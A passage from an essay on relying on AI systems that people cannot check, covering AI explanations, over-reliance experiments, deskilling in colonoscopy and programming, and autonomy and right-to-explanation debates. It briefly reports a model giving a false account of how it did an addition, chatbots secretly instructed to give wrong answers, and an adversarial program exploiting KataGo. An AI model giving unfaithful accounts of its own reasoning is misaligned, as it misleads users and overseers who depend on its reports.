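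Part of this improvement could come from memory. A player who memorises the program's usual openings will score well without understanding them. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues examined about 750,000 professional moves from around the time when a strong Go program became publicly available, and found the biggest improvement early in the game. They point out that uncertainty is greatest then, but that is also when positions repeat most often and memorised moves are most useful. Both studies also measure improvement by the standards of a Go program. That is reasonable because programs play Go so well, but it means that copying a program and understanding it can look much the same in the data.

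A later case is harder to explain as memorization. Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that it won nearly all its games. It won by surrounding a large ring of KataGo's stones, a danger that KataGo badly misjudged. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied the method and used it to beat a leading program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. He evidently understood it, because he had to adapt it to each new game. He probably learned it so quickly because people could describe the idea in a sentence. The games also showed that a superhuman program can be wrong about something a person can see.

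### Getting the model to teach

Schut and colleagues had to extract concepts from AlphaZero without its help, because it cannot talk. In 2025 Been Kim, who worked on that chess study, and other colleagues proposed that people should make use of language models' ability to talk. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* describes the approach, in which a person holds a long conversation with a model whose task is to help her understand, rather than inspecting a passive one. The model tracks what she knows and where she goes wrong, and adjusts its explanations to suit.

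A doctor might tell such a system that she expects a fast pulse to raise a patient's risk. It could show her two patients with the same pulse and very different risks, have her predict the risk of a third, and use her mistake to choose the next example. This is much closer than a list of features to how doctors learn from senior colleagues.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation will not cover everything a model does, and they do not recommend relying on it where a model might be deceptive and the stakes are high. They also note that this kind of teaching is hard to evaluate, because the results depend partly on the student. If one doctor learns a lot and another learns nothing, the difference may come from the doctors. The paper is a proposal, so it doesn't show how well such teaching works.

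Another worry is that an AI tutor could give students a convincing but false account of how it reached its answers, as the model that solved 36 + 59 did when it described carrying the 1. This would be a serious fault if a student wanted to know how the model worked, but often she wants to understand the subject. A child who learned to carry the 1 from that model would have learned a good way to add. Similarly, a clear proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be just as valuable if it bore no relation to how Claude found the original proof.

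For this purpose, an explanation has to be true of the subject, and the student needs a way to check that it is. Mathematicians can check each step of a proof, and chess players can try an idea in a game. But a doctor who has learned a plausible but false account of why patients deteriorate might not discover the mistake for years. The best available test of the teaching is probably to see how students do on new cases without the model's help, as Schut and colleagues did.

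### Whether understanding comes later

Optimists and pessimists can agree about nearly all of this evidence, but they disagree about whether people will eventually understand today's unexplained answers or fall further behind as AI systems produce more of them.

Optimists can point to many cases in which people came to understand a result later. Pharmacologists eventually found out how aspirin works. Lamzouri found a better proof than Claude's within weeks, and nine mathematicians quickly made sense of the result about dots on a page. AI systems may also become much better at explaining. De Toffoli and Duede expect future systems to produce proofs that are both formally certified and fully intelligible. They think mathematicians would still have plenty of work deciding which questions and concepts are worth pursuing.

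But some answers have gone unexplained for a long time. Nobody is sure why lithium works for bipolar disorder. Mathematicians have had a computer proof of the four-colour theorem for fifty years, and in 1997 a second team reduced the number of cases to 633, but people still can't take in the whole argument. There may be no short explanation. Some truths may hold only because many separate cases happen to work out. Better teaching would not help people understand such truths, and an AI system that searches for answers without regard to length may find many of them.

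The rate at which people can understand new results also matters. Suppose AI systems produce 300 results a year that deserve a proper explanation, and mathematicians can understand 100. The backlog grows by 200 a year, even though people understand more mathematics each year than the year before. If the same systems helped mathematicians understand 400 a year, the backlog would shrink. Nguyen could add that most results don't deserve the effort, as was already true of most papers by people. That would shrink the problem, but somebody would still have to read enough of the 722 papers to tell which ones mattered.

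Digesting a model's results takes people who are able and willing to do it. Arpan Sadhukhan, a mathematician at the Indian Institute of Technology Dharwad, has used a lot of AI help in a few of his own papers and says the experience feels different. In *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he fears that brilliant results will pile up while fewer people have the motivation or ability to understand them. This seems to be the most serious part of the medallists' case. Lamzouri could simplify Claude's proof because he had spent years on such problems, and Gowers learned about difference sequences by failing to prove a theorem. If students stop attempting problems that a machine can solve, there may be fewer people like them in twenty years. Universities could still set students those problems and give them credit for explaining what the machines have found,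 but they would have to choose to do so.

The delay is likely to be longer in medicine than in mathematics. If the hospital's software had found a new pattern in patients' records, researchers would need to describe it, guess at a cause and test the guess on patients, which could take many years. Meanwhile the doctor would keep seeing scores like the 68 every night and have to decide what to do with them.

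## How people behave when they cannot check an AI's answer

A hospital that buys risk-scoring software may rely on its doctors to notice when the software gives a low score to a patient who is bleeding. Researchers have run more than a hundred experiments on how well people work with AI advice. In many of them, participants answer questions with an AI system's help, and the researchers, who know the right answers, measure how often people accept wrong advice, which is called over-reliance. A doctor who often makes the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice, is also a poor safeguard.

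### Whether people catch errors

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. The comparisons use Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average assisted person ahead of about 74% of unassisted people. But people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, with a g of −0.23.

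That second average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One team in the collection tried the same set-up on different tasks, with an AI system that was right 73% of the time on each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. In identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help.

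Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the AI. If so, people are least able to catch an AI's errors on tasks where it is better than they are, which is also where they have the most reason to use it. Results varied widely between experiments, though, and the losses came from tasks where people chose among fixed options. When people had to write or draw something, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, but the gain could have been due to chance. The AI systems in these experiments are also old now.

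Newer experiments use chatbots. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people questions with a tempting wrong answer. In a typical question of this type, a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. Many people say that the pen costs 20 cents, but it costs 10. In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short, confident explanation.

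People who had the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. They got 71.0% of the questions right when the chatbot was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty, compared with 45.8% for people who worked alone. They were also more confident in their answers than people who worked alone (77% against 65%), and those who got more questions on which the chatbot was faulty were not reliably less confident.

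Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for when people adopt an AI system's answer as their own with hardly any scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading, as when someone uses a calculator for a sum but still decides what to add up.

The figure of 79.8% makes the chatbot look more harmful than it was. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and people without it were wrong about 54% of the time. Faulty advice raised this to about 69%, adding roughly 14 wrong answers per 100. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so people who had it got about 51% of all questions right, slightly more than people who didn't. Few of them noticed how bad it was, which should worry a hospital.

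People can judge an AI's answers better when they are rewarded for being correct and told when they are wrong. In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. The experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a follow-up to the pooled analysis, argues that researchers should build learning into such experiments, because people who cannot learn also cannot adapt how they work with a system. In medicine, feedback may take years to reach an oncologist, though the doctor on the night shift gets some by morning.

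Bad advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that participants who saw an AI system's answer were less willing to suspend judgment, even when the answer was wrong and the researchers paid them for accuracy. This matters in a hospital because a doctor who knows she is unsure will usually order another test. But the researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong, and they acknowledge that people might behave differently with a system that is usually right.

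People were much better at telling correct AI answers from incorrect ones in an experiment that let them see the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 online workers to judge an AI system's verdicts on claims, such as the claim that a windmill never produces as much energy as it took to build. Each person saw eight claims. For each one, they could open the two documents the system had used before choosing to use its verdict or do more research. They used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the incorrect ones.

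That is still a lot of wrong verdicts, and participants who chose "more research" had not necessarily spotted a mistake. The set-up also made checking unusually easy. In earlier studies, where the evidence was behind a link, people clicked only 10% to 28% of the time, whereas 64% of these participants opened both documents for every claim. In a small pilot, people focused so much on the documents that they ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task to make them pay attention to it. People will apparently check an AI system's answer when the evidence is one click away and they can understand it.

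### Why wrong answers look right

When people can't check an answer, they judge it by how it sounds. This often works when the answer comes from a person. A student who doesn't understand a proof tends to write it badly and dwell on the wrong parts, so a reader can often suspect a mistake before finding it. Terence Tao said in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that bad mathematicians used to be bad mathematical writers too, but that "AI has broken that signal". He said AI systems are much better at sounding right than at being right.

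Suppose an editor receives 100 papers, 50 of which contain a serious error. Suppose also that 40 of the flawed papers are badly written, but only 5 of the sound ones are. An editor who rejects every badly written paper removes 80% of the flawed papers and loses 5 sound ones, without checking any proofs. If AI systems write all 100 papers well, this method removes none of the flawed papers, so the editor will publish many more errors even if the papers contain no more than before.

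Stated confidence can mislead people in a similar way. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI system showed how certain it was of each verdict. People used its verdict 63% of the time when it was more than 50% certain and 47% when it was less certain. But Warren and colleagues had chosen the claims so that the system was no more accurate when it was more certain. The participants couldn't have known this, and paying attention to the figure would have been sensible if the system had been well calibrated. People might respond the same way to any system whose calibration nobody has tested.

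It is less clear how much over-reliance comes from fluent writing. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* lists fluency as one possible cause, along with trust in AI and the greater ease of committing to an answer when one is available, but its experiment doesn't show which matters most. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that Shaw and Nave never tested whether human-like cues cause people to surrender. To test whether fluency does, researchers would have to give people the same wrong answer in polished and clumsy prose. The doctor's 68 comes with no prose, yet it looks equally precise whether it is right or wrong.

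### Whether explanations help

Before chatbots were common, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people catch an AI system's wrong answers, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

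Later evidence is less discouraging but offers little support for explanations as a safeguard. In the pooled analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together. In the fact-checking experiment, the group that saw explanations of the verdict accepted 39.5% of the wrong verdicts. The group that saw explanations of why the system was or wasn't certain accepted 32.1%, and the group that saw only the verdict and the certainty figure accepted 35.5%. These differences could easily be due to chance.

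Participants opened all the evidence 83% of the time in the group without explanations, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them. People evidently treated an explanation as a partial substitute for the documents. This did no measurable harm here, perhaps because most people still opened at least one document. It could do more harm if the documents took longer to read, or if a user had only the explanation to look at.

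Participants rated the written explanations as more helpful than the bare verdict, but they made no better decisions with them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the fact-checking experiment, distinguishes faithfulness from two qualities that are easy to confuse with it. An explanation is plausible if people find it clear and coherent, and useful if it helps them do what they are trying to do. A company that asks its customers whether they like the explanations is mostly measuring plausibility.

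Explanations probably help less than expected because a system can usually produce a plausible one for either answer. All the explanations in the fact-checking experiment supported the system's verdict, even when it was wrong. To help a user catch errors, an explanation has to look different when the answer is wrong, so it has to mention something she can check. If the software listed very fast breathing as the reason for the 68, and the doctor could see the patient breathing calmly, she would know something was wrong. An explanation that the score reflected "a complex pattern of vital signs" would give her nothing to check. Some of the participants caught errors by noticing that an explanation misdescribed a document they had open.

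This evidence is limited because the fact-checkers were not experts, they saw only eight claims, and the explanations came from a fairly small model whose text the researchers had tidied up. Doctors might make better use of explanations in their own field. But nothing in these experiments suggests that a hospital can rely on doctors to catch its software's mistakes just because the software explains its answers.

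### Fewer errors and fewer checks

A more accurate system can lead to more undetected errors if people check it less. Suppose a hospital uses software that is wrong about 10% of patients, and its doctors, knowing this, check carefully enough to catch half of the errors. The undetected errors affect 5% of patients. The hospital then switches to software that is wrong about only 6% of patients, but the doctors come to trust it and catch only a tenth of the errors, so undetected errors now affect 5.4% of patients.

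| | Errors per 1,000 answers | Caught | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 100 | 50 | 50 (5%) |
| New software | 60 | 6 | 54 (5.4%) |

The share of answers that are wrong and undetected is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that people miss. The new software would leave fewer undetected errors than the old only if the doctors caught more than one in six of its errors. They could therefore become much less vigilant before the improvement disappeared, but they could not stop checking altogether.

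The table doesn't count the correct advice that doctors reject. Suppose that in checking the old software carefully, they also wrongly overrule 3% of its 900 correct answers. That adds 27 mistakes, for a total of 77. If they wrongly overrule only 0.5% of the new software's 940 correct answers, that adds about 5, for a total of 59. The new software then leads to fewer mistakes overall, even though doctors miss more of its errors. To find out which system is safer for patients, a hospital would need to count the mistakes in doctors' final decisions, because the software's accuracy alone isn't enough to tell.

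It is uncertain whether doctors would relax that much. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the fact-checking experiment, people who trusted the system more made less use of the evidence. Both results compare trusting people with wary ones, so neither shows that the same person checks less when a system improves. People probably do, because checking takes effort and finds fewer errors as the system gets better. If a system is wrong once in 10,000 answers, a user may never see an error, which makes it hard to stay alert for one.

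### Whether skills fade

People can catch errors only if they have the skill to recognise them, and they may lose that skill if a system does the work for them. The best-known evidence of this deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. Many hospitals now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

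Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such a system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

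Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him, and speculated that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible. Other causes are possible because the study did not assign patients at random. For example, if doctors preferred to use the AI on patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, the patients given ordinary colonoscopies would have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but that doesn't rule this out. According to HMP Global Learning Network, they concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection.

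*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the procedures in which a doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
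|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once they stopped using it, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when their unassisted work got worse, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Perhaps people lose some alertness while they have AI help and regain it when the help ends. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to depend on the AI, since it didn't improve their results even while they used it.

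But the Norwegian trial can't rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends down to an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The doctors also estimated the size of growths by eye, so a change in how they judged size could look like a change in how many they found.

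A third study, by Okumura and colleagues in Japan, followed doctors for three years and found that their detection rates without AI did not decline. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But doctors also gain experience in three years, which could hide a loss of skill. Together, the colonoscopy studies give hospitals reason to monitor for deskilling, but they don't establish that it is common or lasting.

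There is stronger evidence that AI can keep people from learning a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial in which programmers learned to use a code library that was new to them. InfoQ (2026) reports that there were 52 programmers, mostly junior. Half could use an AI assistant, and all then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 17% lower. Engineer's Codex reports an effect of about three quarters of a standard deviation, with the biggest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group also did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

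How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Those who asked it about concepts scored 65% or more on the quiz, while those who had it write their code scored below 40%. Asking for explanations and writing the code yourself may well be good advice, but the trial can't confirm it because participants chose how to use the assistant. The ones who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able, and might have scored well anyway. The trial was also small, with only 26 people in each group. It tested them right after the tasks, so it doesn't show how much either group remembered a month later.

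Larger studies suggest the same, although they can't establish causes as firmly. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practise and compete at programming, from 2018 to 2025. Users improved more slowly if their practice records showed more of a pattern that the study links to AI use, except for those on the rosters of elite competitions. The study explains this exception by arguing that competitions which forbid AI select people who use it to support their practice and exclude those who use it to avoid practising. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they learned from them. It contrasts this with calculators and search engines, which saved time without a similar loss, presumably because students still had to work out how to solve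 the problem.

The programmers' ability to find errors suffered most, and that is the main skill a person needs to supervise an AI system's code. If this finding holds more widely, a company's next generation of supervisors might never have learned to do the work they supervise.

### Dependence as a division of labour

Most of this won't alarm some people, since experts already depend on one another for work they can't check, as Hardwig's physicists did. Kevin Buzzard told Live Science that some mathematics papers have 20 authors and nobody who understands the whole paper, and he considers this fine. On this view, a doctor who now finds fewer growths without AI has lost nothing important if she will always have the AI, and she could spend the time she saves on her patients. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), which is about software teams, describes offloading work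 to AI as a rational choice. Even Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because a person may do best by deferring to a system more accurate than she is.

The experiments support this reply. People judging hotel reviews would have been right more often if they had accepted everything the AI told them. When tests on the cases in question show that a system is clearly better than its users, asking every user to second-guess it may only add mistakes. A hospital might do better to have a few specialists test the software thoroughly than to rely on hundreds of tired doctors to catch its errors at night.

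But people can divide labour sensibly only if they know which tasks they have handed over and how well the system does them. Shaw and Nave's participants mostly didn't know this. They followed a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and using it made them more confident. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* similarly argues that programmers may overestimate how well they understand their software, and so not notice what they have lost until they need it. Buzzard's 20 authors can also question one another, whereas the doctor can't question her 68.

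Few experiments have tested dividing a task between people and AI. In more than 95% of the systems in the pooled analysis, the AI advised and the person decided, so both did the whole task. Only three experiments assigned some parts to people and others to the AI in advance. On average, the combination did slightly better than either the person or the AI alone, but with so little data the difference could easily have been due to chance. People may be poor at checking AI systems mainly because the task doesn't suit them.

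### Effects over years

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and the Polish study compared periods of three months. These studies can show that people accept wrong answers today, or that a beginner learns less from an exercise, but they can't show what ten years of daily use does to a doctor's judgment. Small losses might add up, or people might adapt as they discover where a system fails. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants who got feedback adapted within a few questions.

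*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better data will be hard to get. Controlled studies can measure whether people learn, but only in small groups. AI companies' usage records cover huge numbers of people, but they show what people produce with AI, not what they could do without it. The paper warns that if AI were eroding learning at scale, the available data might not reveal it. It does not claim that current evidence proves this is happening.

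The systems also change faster than anyone can study them. Shaw and Nave used GPT-4o, as did the trial on programmers, and much better models have since replaced it. A newer model would get nearly all of Shaw and Nave's questions right unless it had hidden instructions to answer wrongly, and its remaining errors would probably be on questions that its users also find hard. Researchers could study the effects of long dependence by assigning some trainee doctors to work with AI and others to work without it, then testing them all without AI every year. Hospitals are already buying the software, though, and such a trial would take most of a decade.

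## Dependence on opaque systems and personal autonomy

The doctor on the night shift can decide how much weight to give the score of 68. Many people have no such choice, because a bank, an employer or a government agency uses the system and tells them only the result. Suppose a bank's system rejects a woman's application for a $20,000 loan to open a bakery, and nobody can tell her why. Even if the system is more accurate than any loan officer and was right to refuse her, some philosophers think the lack of an explanation harms her autonomy, meaning her ability to govern her own life by reasons she can examine and endorse.

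### Not knowing how to change the outcome

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, imagines a system called GOV-1 that uses a questionnaire to pick people for every government job. To set aside the usual complaints about opaque systems, Vaassen assumes that GOV-1 picks better candidates than any committee or rival system, that applicants can demand a second assessment, and that the government is accountable for GOV-1's mistakes. But applicants don't know how GOV-1 weighs their answers, so a student who wants a government job can't tell whether to work for better grades, spend a year abroad or stay in the student union. She also can't judge how much family life to give up for the job.

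His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People shape their lives partly by preparing for important decisions that others will make about them.
2. To prepare, they have to know what affects those decisions.
3. A system is opaque to them to the extent that they can't grasp what causes its outcomes.
4. So an opaque system that makes life-changing decisions undermines their autonomy, however accurate and fair it is.

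Vaassen defines a cause as something that would change the outcome, or its probability, if it changed while the other causes stayed the same. The woman with the bakery therefore needs to know about patterns that hold in many circumstances, not about the network's weights. An applicant would gain little from learning that a Twitter name without numerals raises the chances of one small group by 0.02%.

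Not knowing something often upsets people's plans without wronging them. A baker who can't predict the price of flour will also plan badly. The bank's case is presumably different because the bank chose this way of making decisions and could have chosen another. Committees can be just as opaque, and Vaassen accepts that his argument applies to them too.

### Contesting a decision

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* starts from a broader interest that she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. She thinks powerful institutions that people can't realistically avoid are legitimate and fair only if people can do these things. In 2009, for example, Washington, D.C. set out to improve its schools by evaluating teachers with a complex, secret model called IMPACT. Teachers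 who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why.

Vredenburgh argues that people need different explanations for planning and for contesting decisions. Planning requires a causal explanation of what generally leads to the outcome they want. Contesting a decision requires what she calls a normative explanation, which gives the rule and the reasons for thinking it appropriate.

Her example is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him after a personality test. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw that the tests might amount to discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family. If they learned only that they had scored "red", they wouldn't know whether they had anything to complain about.

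Knowing the general rule an algorithm follows can be enough to challenge its decisions. The Australian government used an algorithm to find people who had received too much in benefits. The algorithm spread each person's annual income evenly over every fortnight of the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned $1,000 in each of 26 fortnights, including those in which she had no work and claimed benefits. Once people knew the method, many could show, without a detailed explanation of their own case, that their debt notices were wrong.

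A right to explanation would also have drawbacks, so Vredenburgh asks institutions to provide only a high-level description of their rules and free experts to help people use it. She accepts that a simple description of a complex model may be somewhat inaccurate. She would rule out opaque systems where a decision can do serious harm and people have no chance to learn how to comply with the rules.

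Her demand for reasons is hard to meet with a neural network. The bank could say that it lends to people who are likely to repay, and that its model predicts this well. That is a reason to use the model, but it doesn't tell the woman why any particular fact about her should count against her. But Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that a general right to more than this is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted, according to *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, a notice from MINT, a research group on the ethics of AI.

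### A loan refusal with and without a list

If a bank rejects a woman's application without giving reasons, she can't tell whether to save for another year, try a different bank or give up. The bank may even have recorded her income wrongly. She could apply again, but she would have to guess what to change.

Suppose the bank instead sends her this list:

| Change to her application | Result |
|---|---|
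| Borrow $15,000 instead of $20,000 | Approved |
| Earn $6,000 more a year in the same job | Approved |
| Live two years longer at the same address | Approved |
| Pay off her credit card | Still refused |

The bank can produce this list without understanding its model by running altered copies of her application and seeing which ones pass. If the form has 20 entries and the bank tries five alternatives for each, there are 100 single changes and 4,750 pairs of changes to test. A computer could easily test them all.

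From the list, she knows that she could borrow $15,000 and buy a second-hand oven, and that she shouldn't empty her savings to pay off the card. If she had also read in it that she would have got the loan without her two missed payments, and she had never missed one, she would know that the bank's records were wrong. The list therefore undoes much of the harm that concerns Vaassen, although the model is as opaque as before.

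But she can seldom change one thing and keep everything else the same. She may have to change jobs to earn $6,000 more. If the model adds 10 points for the higher income but takes off 15 for having just started a job, following the bank's advice will leave her 5 points worse off. Banks also tend to show the smallest change that would work, and Vaassen points out that what counts as small depends on the person. Some applicants can find a better-paid job more easily than they can move house, but not all can. He wants people to get a variety of realistic options. The bank would also have to honour the list for some months, because retraining the model may change the answers.

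Lists have drawbacks for other people too. If students learned that GOV-1 favoured members of debating clubs, they might join only for that reason, and membership would become a weaker sign of their skills. In response to this kind of gaming, Vredenburgh suggests telling people what tends to make borrowers repay, because someone who acts on that should become a better risk. But if the bank's model relies on something else, such as how long people stay at one address, the woman won't learn from general advice about repayment how to get a loan from this bank.

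The list is least useful if she wants to object. It shows that her address made a difference, but not why it should. If the bank explained that people who move frequently tend to miss payments, she could reply that she moved because her landlord sold the flat. Without that explanation, she can say only that the rule seems unfair. She might stay at the same address for two more years to satisfy the rule, and her plan might work, but she would be planning her life around a rule she thinks is senseless.

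### What European law requires

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency. A phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles such a customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her data. Giving her a formula is not enough, but telling her how much different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

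This right covers only automated decisions, and Vaassen noted in 2022 that an institution might avoid it by giving a human a minor role in the decision. The Court narrowed this gap in 2023 by holding that a credit score can count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions people make with the help of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. People who think such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed its rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably won't be of much use before then. It is unlikely to cover the hospital's risk score,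 because most medical software falls under a different part of the Act.

Neither law clearly requires the bank to explain why an address should matter. The laws also don't help a student who wants to know how to qualify for a job years before she applies, and they don't prohibit a model just because nobody can explain it.

### Decisions the public cannot follow

Governments can use opaque systems on whole populations. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions and so limit how people can take part in them, not one in which machines seize power. For example, a tax office might let an algorithm choose whom to audit while an inspector keeps the right to overrule it. An inspector who can't follow the algorithm's choices has little basis for overruling any of them.

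Danaher argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, treats this as the standard argument against rule by algorithm. Danaher's concern is distinct from privacy, because people might consent to every use of their data and still not understand what a government does with it.

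Danaher gives the example of Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm assigns each item to any free shelf. Everyone understands that this is meant to save space and time, but nobody could find the items without the software. He fears that governments could gradually reach a similar position by adopting one useful system after another. If a system finds likely tax evaders, he thinks citizens should be able to scrutinise the factors it uses, though not every detail, as well as know its purpose.

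Citizens also depend on human experts, since few can explain how a central bank sets interest rates. Danaher's reply to this comparison is that such dependence is a compromise that people should overcome if they can. A stronger reply is that an opposition party can hire its own economist to follow the central bank's reasoning and dispute it in public, whereas nobody can do this for a system that is opaque to every expert. The party could still test the system's results. If it found that a tax office's system selected poor people for audits more often than equally dishonest rich people, parliament could change the system or drop it. So the public can debate what an opaque system does, but is less able to debate the reasons for a particular decision. Seth Lazar argues, according to MINT's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, that people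 must be able to know about governing power and challenge it, which opaque systems may make impossible.

Danaher doesn't want governments to give these systems up, because they can collect more tax and may be less biased than officials. But he is pessimistic about the remedies. Human review fails if the reviewers can't understand the system, and if only a few experts can, they gain too much power. He also considers giving every citizen an AI assistant to explain the government's algorithms, but citizens would then have to trust whoever built the assistant. He adds that top chess players may be at a disadvantage when teamed with a computer, because they second-guess it too much. Citizens might similarly get the best results by doing whatever their assistants advised, which would leave them no more involved than before.

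In his 2018 essay *How the Enlightenment Ends*, former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger called society unprepared for AI. He worried that AI might reach the goals people set for it but "be unable to explain the rationale for its conclusions", and that people who merely accepted the results could lose the capacity to reason for themselves. He also wondered whether AlphaGo's moves were beyond the human brain. Go players have since learned a lot from such programs, but a game of Go ends with a clear winner, and players can try the same move again. A government that follows an AI system's advice about a treaty may never find out whether another policy would have worked better. If its leaders can justify the policy only by citing the system's record, voters can't judge the reasoning behind it.

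### Choosing to rely on a better judge

A person can also lose control over her own beliefs, even if nobody uses a system to make decisions about her. Epistemic autonomy means forming and revising beliefs by assessing reasons for oneself, including reasons to rely on others. Someone who never needs a loan may lose this autonomy by believing whatever a chatbot tells her, while the woman who wants a bakery may keep it and think clearly about the bank, even though she is unable to plan.

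Relying on a better judge can be an autonomous choice. A patient who compares two oncologists, picks the one with the better results and follows his advice has used her own judgment, even though she hasn't assessed the evidence about her tumour. The same should be true if she relies on an AI system and has good evidence that it is more accurate than she is.

A person who decides once to rely on an AI system and can never reconsider has stopped governing her beliefs. The decision has to stay open to review by someone able to review it. This can be difficult with an opaque system, because a developer may change it without her noticing, and she may have lost the skills to spot its errors. Asking the system whether she should keep trusting it does not give her an independent check.

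However, she doesn't have to do the reviewing herself. Few patients can assess a surgeon's work, but a medical board can, and a patient can go elsewhere if the board finds a problem. Independent testers could review an AI system in the same way, as long as they publish their results and users are free to stop using it. This seems to meet the objection for factual questions whose answers people can eventually check.

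Testers can't check a system's answers about what matters to a patient as easily as they can check its predictions. Suppose a treatment would probably give her four more months but leave her too ill to travel. A system may predict both effects better than her doctor can, but no record of right answers shows whether the extra months are worth it to her. The system could tell her what similar patients later said they were glad to have chosen, which she might find very helpful, but she would still have to decide whether she cared about the same things.

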